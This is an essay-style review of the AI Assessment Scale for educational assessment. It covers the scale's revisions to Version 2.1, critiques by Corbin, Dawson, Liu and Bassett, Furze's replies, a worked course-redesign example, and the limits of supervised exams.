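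In teaching, such help is called scaffolding, and a teacher normally removes it gradually as the learner improves. Perkins and colleagues point out that AI remains available, so teachers have to consider how it can support learning without replacing it. This seriously limits the comparison with scaffolding. A student may write five good essays from chatbot outlines and still be unable to organise the sixth alone. The teacher would find out only by taking the chatbot away, which Version 2 never requires.

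A teacher could supply the missing step by following a Level 2 task with a Level 1 task on the same skill. Idaho Pressbooks suggests nearly the opposite order as one option, with little or no AI while students build foundational skills and more once they are competent. In that order, AI is not a scaffold in Vygotsky's sense, because students get it after they have learned to work without it.

Scaffolding also depends on someone noticing how much help each learner needs, which can't be done by choosing one level for the whole class. *AI Friction Scale* (Beckwith, 2025), an adaptation by a teacher at a school in Tulsa, Oklahoma, addresses this at Level 1. It tells students who struggle to start or structure a task on their own to treat the difficulty as "unproductive friction" and talk to their instructor.

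Perkins and colleagues reject chatbots as personal tutors for students who learn apart from their peers, because of the social side of the theory. But Furze had earlier listed custom-made course tutors as a use of AI at Level 3. The two positions are compatible if students also discuss the chatbot's answers with their class, but neither the graphic nor the preprint's Level 3 example includes this step.

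### From the preprint to the 2025 paper and Version 2.1

Perkins and colleagues posted the preprint on 12 December 2024 and did not update it. In January 2025, Roe, Perkins and Furze released *From Assessment to Practice*, a guide to using the scale in teaching English as a foreign language. Perkins, Roe and Furze published the peer-reviewed version of the preprint in late September 2025 as *Reimagining the Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale*. It appeared in the Journal of University Teaching and Learning Practice, 22(7), which had also published Version 1. Furze wrote that peer review had led to "more refinements and conversations", but did not list the refinements.

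The journal paper keeps the social theory of learning, the practical examples and the description of AI Exploration as an additional level. Its abstract puts more weight on redesign than the preprint's, which named open dialogue about AI and support for redesigning assessments as two purposes. In the paper, Perkins and colleagues still call the scale a communication tool, but also say they developed it into a redesign framework to improve validity.

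Perkins, Roe and Furze added the aim of clarifying the scale's "intended and unintended applications". In the preprint, they had promised a detailed discussion of superficial uses towards the end, but its conclusion does not contain one. They also updated their description of where the scale is used, from more than a dozen countries and at least 12 languages to hundreds of institutions and 30 languages. These figures show that the scale is popular, but not whether it improves assessment, and in the preprint they had called for more research on its effects on learning and validity.

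Learning Innovation Practice Ltd, which owns and maintains the scale, published Version 2.1 in 2026. According to Idaho Pressbooks, the new version keeps the names, order, colours and circular design of Version 2 but rewrites the descriptions so that the levels represent five kinds of task instead of five degrees of permission. Each level now has a single statement for teachers and students.

Version 2.1 also separates the choice of level from the choice of working conditions. Level 1 still requires a controlled environment, but teachers may supervise tasks at the other levels too. For example, students could do a Level 4 task in a supervised computer lab, where they direct an approved AI tool and explain their decisions. The scale now also allows for a task in which students plan with a chatbot for half an hour and then write by hand, with a teacher present to enforce the limit.

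## Criticism and defence of the revised scale, 2025 and 2026

Phillip Dawson's work on validity informed much of the 2024 revision, and Danny Liu had proposed replacing scales with a menu of AI uses. In *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025), they and Thomas Corbin of Deakin University argue more broadly against relying on rules about AI. They say that universities have mostly changed what they tell students, but need to change the assessment tasks.

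The first kind of change, which they call discursive, gives students instructions but leaves the task as it was, so its success "depends entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". A structural change alters the task so that it works whether or not students follow instructions. Writing "no AI" at the top of a take-home essay is a discursive change, while moving the essay into a supervised room is a structural one. Having a tutor sign off the data that students collect in a lab is also structural, because students must then analyse those data and cannot have a chatbot invent others.

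A discursive change works only if students understand the rule, choose to follow it and face some check on their compliance. Corbin and his co-authors doubt all three. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Corbin et al. (2025) on "Talk is cheap"*, lists distinctions that students may find hard to draw, such as correcting grammar without altering meaning. Micallef and Petrovska (2026), in *Structuring Transparency*, describe a study at King's Business School in which 74% of students did not complete a mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet. In interviews, students blamed fear of the consequences, unclear guidance, uneven enforcement and the example of their peers. The figure shows how easily students ignore an instruction, but not how many broke a limit on AI use. No detector is reliable enough to check whether students kept to such a limit.

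Traffic lights work because cameras, police and fines enforce them. A university that uses the same colours without a way to enforce them creates what Corbin and his co-authors call an "enforcement illusion". They also describe a "discursive paradox", in which more detailed rules only widen the gap between what teachers can specify and what they can verify. If they are right, five levels are worse than three colours when teachers use them as rules.

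The paper's abstract gives only traffic lights as an example, but Carrigan's *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (2026) includes the AIAS in its summary of discursive approaches. Potkalitsky's *Talk is cheap*, a newsletter essay on the same research, applies the argument directly to the AIAS. He finds the levels more nuanced than a stoplight but the problem "identical", and cites Furze's own slogan that permitting any use permits all use.

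In a passage quoted in the economics blog post *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), Corbin and his co-authors accept that scales may help teachers think about how students could use AI in a task. However, they expect a merely discursive change to do "more harm than good" for validity.

Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, thinks this is overstated. He argues that most students want to learn and follow the rules, and that clear expectations help them do both. He adds that a shared vocabulary makes AI easier to discuss and lets norms develop. These are good reasons to explain AI use to students, but they concern learning rather than what a mark proves. His third reason, that clear rules allow more precise misconduct procedures, is weaker because a university still needs evidence of what the student did.

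### What a label adds to a redesigned task

Perkins, Roe and Furze could reply that Version 2 is a framework for redesigning tasks, and therefore for making structural changes. They set out how they wanted teachers to use it in a September 2025 commentary, *How (not) to use the AI Assessment Scale*. Perkins and colleagues list four kinds of poor implementation:

- "No AI" labels that nobody can enforce
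- levels added to existing assessments without any change to the assessments
- neglect of unequal access to AI
- policies that put control first and encourage "performance theatre"

In his post about the commentary, Furze accepts that many misinterpretations "are on our shoulders", particularly where people still use Version 1 believing that levels can contain AI. He also concedes that the scale may have been too ambiguous in places. But he declines to say that schools are "doing it wrong", since they are responding to pressure from governments, regulators and standardised tests. Version 1 is still around; the University of Colorado Boulder page, for example, runs from "No AI Use" to "Full AI Use", as that version did.

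The commentary makes seven recommendations. Suppose that Dr Rao teaches 60 second-year public health students, who write a take-home report on how a care home should reduce flu among its residents. The task sheet says "Level 2", and nothing else has changed since 2022. She could apply the recommendations like this:

| Recommendation | What Dr Rao does |
|---|---|
| Audit the validity of current assessments | She finds that a third of the marks reward structure and style, although the course is meant to teach students to weigh evidence. She drops those marks. |
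| Choose a level, then redesign the brief, evidence trail and marking criteria | She chooses Level 3. Students may draft with AI, but they also submit the three claims that matter most, with reasons for trusting each source, and discuss the report with her for ten minutes. |
| State permitted and prohibited uses plainly, and back them up through structural redesign | She writes: "You may use AI for the report. You may not use it in the discussion." |
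| Build a chain of evidence over time | Students write a short supervised memo in week 4, submit the report in week 8 and discuss it in week 9. |
| Align approaches within the faculty | Other public health courses adopt the same wording. |
| Train staff | The markers give the brief to a chatbot, mark the result, and practise scoring two recorded discussions. |
| Guarantee access to the required tools | The university gives every student an account with the same chatbot. |

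For the audit, Bellamy (2025) offers a useful test in *Applying the AI Assessment Scale (AIAS)*. A task is vulnerable if students can complete significant portions of it with AI without showing their own knowledge, as they could with Dr Rao's old report. In the new discussion, Dr Rao tells each student that the care home has lost half its budget and asks what they would cut. A student who understands the evidence can answer even if a chatbot wrote the report, but one who submitted it unread will struggle.

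The "Level 3" label adds nothing to the validity of the result. If Dr Rao now deletes it from the task sheet, students still get the same brief, criteria and discussion, and their marks are as valid as before. A chatbot can still earn most of the marks on the old report if she only adds the label to it.

The scale may help a teacher when she is deciding what a task should assess. It may also help a programme director notice that no assessment in three years requires students to work unaided. A commenter from Queen Mary University of London describes a similar use below Potkalitsky's essay. Red means a structurally secure assessment, such as an invigilated exam, amber means that AI is optional and the task may need redesigning, and green means that the task requires AI. The labels show staff which assessments need work. Two lanes would show much the same, though, so this use supports sorting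 assessments but doesn't justify having five levels.

The danger is that teachers will do no more than choose a label. At Ontario Tech University, whose *AI in Assessment Scale* adapts the AIAS to six levels, instructors pick a level for each assignment and add its icon or description. An instructor could do that in a minute without changing the assignment itself. Crawford (2026), in a journal editorial, describes the AIAS as "superimposed" on assessment systems that few people have properly examined.

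Redesign also takes time. Dr Rao's discussions take 10 hours for 60 students and would take 50 hours for 300. Carrigan doubts that assessment based on students' working process is reliable without small classes and stable relationships between teachers and students. Large courses tend to move this kind of assessment onto digital platforms, where it is much less secure. He worries that trust in qualifications could collapse before universities finish the structural redesign, so he wants clearer rules in the meantime.

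### Adoption and evidence of effect

The scale kept spreading during this debate. In December 2024 it was available in at least 12 languages. A list Furze posted in March 2025 includes 28 translations, covering 24 languages if Dutch, Portuguese and Chinese are each counted once. McCaleb, Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Between Imperative and Panic*, an interview with Furze published in July, put the number at over 20 languages. By September, Furze reported more than 30 translations. Some of the growth may come from comparing counts of languages with counts of translations.

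No controlled study of Version 2 appears to exist, and the Vietnam pilot tested only Version 1. A useful trial would compare three groups of courses. Teachers would keep the old tasks in the first group, redesign them with the scale in the second, and spend the same time redesigning them without the scale in the third. Only a comparison of the second and third groups could show whether the scale adds value beyond that of redesign alone.

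In *Generative AI as a Design Variable*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have not yet established whether "AI collaboration", the name of Level 3, is a coherent skill that teachers can assess. They start from the claim a teacher wants to make about a student and ask what evidence would support it. If the claim is about unaided ability and AI would contaminate the evidence, the teacher restricts AI. If the skill is working with AI in the discipline, the teacher requires students to use AI and collects their prompts, critiques and revisions. In intermediate cases, the teacher may allow AI to support the less important parts of a task.

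Gao and colleagues tried the second option with two tasks in an introductory physics course, and found that they could observe students' skill in working with AI and score it with a rubric. The result is encouraging for courses that teach such skills, but the study did not test the AIAS. Their middle option also has a familiar problem, because a student who is given a chatbot that offers only hints can open another one at home.

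### Bassett's critique

In May 2026, Mark Bassett, academic lead for AI at Charles Sturt University in Australia, published a much harsher attack, *Blinded by the (traffic) lights*. Bassett (2026) argues that "AI use scales" crowd out legitimate responses to AI. He describes a level as a label that expresses an institution's preference about conditions it does not control. In his view, students who follow the guidance suffer because their classmates may not follow it.

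He also calls the middle levels incoherent, since one piece of work can satisfy one level and violate the next. For example, a student asks a chatbot for a detailed essay plan and gets back forty nearly finished sentences. This counts as planning, which Level 2 of Version 2 covers, but also as drafting, which belongs to Level 3. Chatbot output does not separate the two, and AI features in everyday software make it hard to say when a student is using AI at all. Micallef and Petrovska note that students may not know whether they have "used AI" when programming tools autocomplete their code or search engines show AI summaries.

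Version 2.1 partly solves the problem of overlap, because a teacher who assesses the planning itself at Level 2 no longer has to decide where planning ended. The problem remains for anyone who treats the levels as permissions, and many institutions still present them that way.

Bassett also argues that defenders of these scales dismiss criticism as misinterpretation and define the scales by what they are not, so that no criticism can count against them. He has some grounds for this. In his June 2025 post on how he uses the scale, Furze included a section on what the AIAS is not, starting with "an assessment security instrument", and called the scale "just an idea" that readers could interpret however they liked, which leaves critics with nothing definite to refute. But the charge does not fit everything the scale's authors have written. The seven recommendations are positive advice, and teachers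 can test a task against Version 2.1's condition for Level 3, that AI alone should not be able to meet the standard.

Bassett does not object to every classification. The University of Oxford's *Exploring AI in academic contexts* presents the AI Inherent Risk Scale, which he developed with Kelly Webb-Davies and Ella Wicks to classify tasks that use generative AI. Webb-Davies, who works at Oxford, takes a milder view of labels, accepting in *Proof or it didn't happen* that they can signal expectations and illustrate different uses of AI, but not that they can produce defensible evidence of what a student did.

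### Furze's "Beyond Scales"

Furze's two "Beyond Scales" essays appeared the same month. He listed Bassett's essay among his references but did not answer it point by point. In the newsletter that introduced the essays, he conceded that simple frameworks, "including ours", could not account for all the complexity of AI in education. In the essay on theory, he asked whether categories and levels were still the right approach.

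Furze attributes much of the trouble to "lethal mutations", Dylan Wiliam's term for sound educational practices losing their effect as they spread. Vince Wall, a history teacher, had applied the term to the AIAS. Furze gives an example from his own teaching, when he resented having to write lesson objectives, so he put vague ones on the board for passing school leaders to see and taught as he liked.

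The comparison is generous to the scale, because Wiliam was describing practices with evidence behind them, and Furze acknowledges that the AIAS is a heuristic, not an empirical finding. If nobody has shown that the original works, it is hard to tell a mutation from an ordinary result of using it. Teachers who put a level on an unchanged essay in 2024 were not distorting Version 1 very much, since its authors had offered Level 3 as a stop-gap for traditional assignments.

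Jason Lodge, whose 2024 guide listed the AIAS as an example framework, thinks scales are no longer sufficient. In a 2026 talk at Deakin, which Furze quotes at length, Lodge said people use several AI tools at once for several tasks, so sorting uses into appropriate and inappropriate is "a really crude categorisation". Furze agrees, but says most students and teachers do not work this way yet. He writes that students in most classrooms are using AI to edit, proofread and summarise.

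Even these ordinary uses can span more than one level of the scale. Micallef and Petrovska cite a survey of 23,218 students in 109 countries, who mostly used ChatGPT to brainstorm, summarise texts and find articles. Fewer used it for writing. According to Times Higher Education's *GenAI has not broken assessment it has exposed it*, the same student may use AI as a tutor, a thinking partner and a production tool within one assignment. Lodge's objection therefore does not depend on students adopting more advanced tools.

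In the companion essay on practice, Furze describes five adaptations that he considers improvements:

- Saskatoon Public Schools in Canada removed the numbers and mixed up the icons, so that the categories became parallel options. Staff there found that conversations moved from whether AI was allowed to what it was for.
- A University of Queensland team used the scale to write prompts for AI agents that question students during a task, so that teachers can assess the interaction itself.
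- The Medical University of South Carolina redrew the scale as a cycle, renamed the categories and piloted it in its College of Health Professions in 2025.
- Jason Gulya's students at Berkeley College give each step of their writing a level and defend the choice.
- Jane Beckwith's AI Friction Scale turns the levels into settings on a dial, with a reason for each and signs that a student is ready for it.

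Several of these adaptations abandon the ladder of permissions that made the original easy to understand. Queensland's is the most clearly structural, because the teacher can see the AI use as it happens. Gulya's depends on honest reporting, and he admits that a teacher sees only the products a student makes along the way, never the process itself. Furze reports enthusiasm and wider uptake but no measured results, so the five cases show how people have improved the design but don't establish whether their students learn more.

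### The limits of supervised assessment

Lodge regards the two-lane model as the best available answer to the immediate problem of securing degrees. Furze expects it to suffer the same fate as his own model, and he has already met schools that use it to justify high-stakes exams. Lodge himself distinguishes schools from universities, because schoolteachers have small classes and see their students often, so they can build up evidence of what each student knows without an exam hall.

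In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, called on universities to protect the integrity of assessment. The Guardian summarised this as a call to return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, replied that securing assessment does not mean scrapping coursework.

Supervision can also reduce validity. Glessmer points out that a timed, handwritten exam partly tests how quickly students write and how well they cope with pressure. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that oral exams have a similar fault if examiners reward fluency over understanding, which penalises students who stammer. Dr Rao would need to mark the content of her students' answers rather than their fluency. After Lodge's talk, Sue Sharpe of Deakin pointed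 out that many assistive technologies now contain AI, so a technology-free room may exclude disabled students. Furze adds that students who receive an exemption risk being accused of playing the system.

Another objection is to the sharp division itself. In *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2025), which Furze cites, Curtis calls an all-or-none approach to AI "insupportable". Rejecting that approach leaves room for guidance like that of the AIAS, even if nobody can enforce it. Assigning a task to a lane does not guarantee that the task is good, either. Corbin, Dawson and Liu warn that calling an assessment "open" without redesigning it preserves the enforcement illusion.

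Wearable AI threatens both frameworks. Furze draws on *On AI glasses and wearable AI in assessment* (2026), in which Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson identify two conditions for keeping AI out of a room. AI use has to be separable from the student's own thinking, and it has to produce behaviour that an invigilator could notice. A student reading an answer inside her glasses may look like one who is thinking. If invigilators cannot tell the difference, the AIAS loses Level 1 and Sydney's lane 1 loses its AI-free exams. Supervised tasks that allow AI would still be possible, but they cannot show what a student can do alone.

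Dawson told the audience at Lodge's talk that his "secret worry" was that nobody would find a way to certify students' abilities without excluding AI from some assessments. Lodge replied that Dawson could be right.
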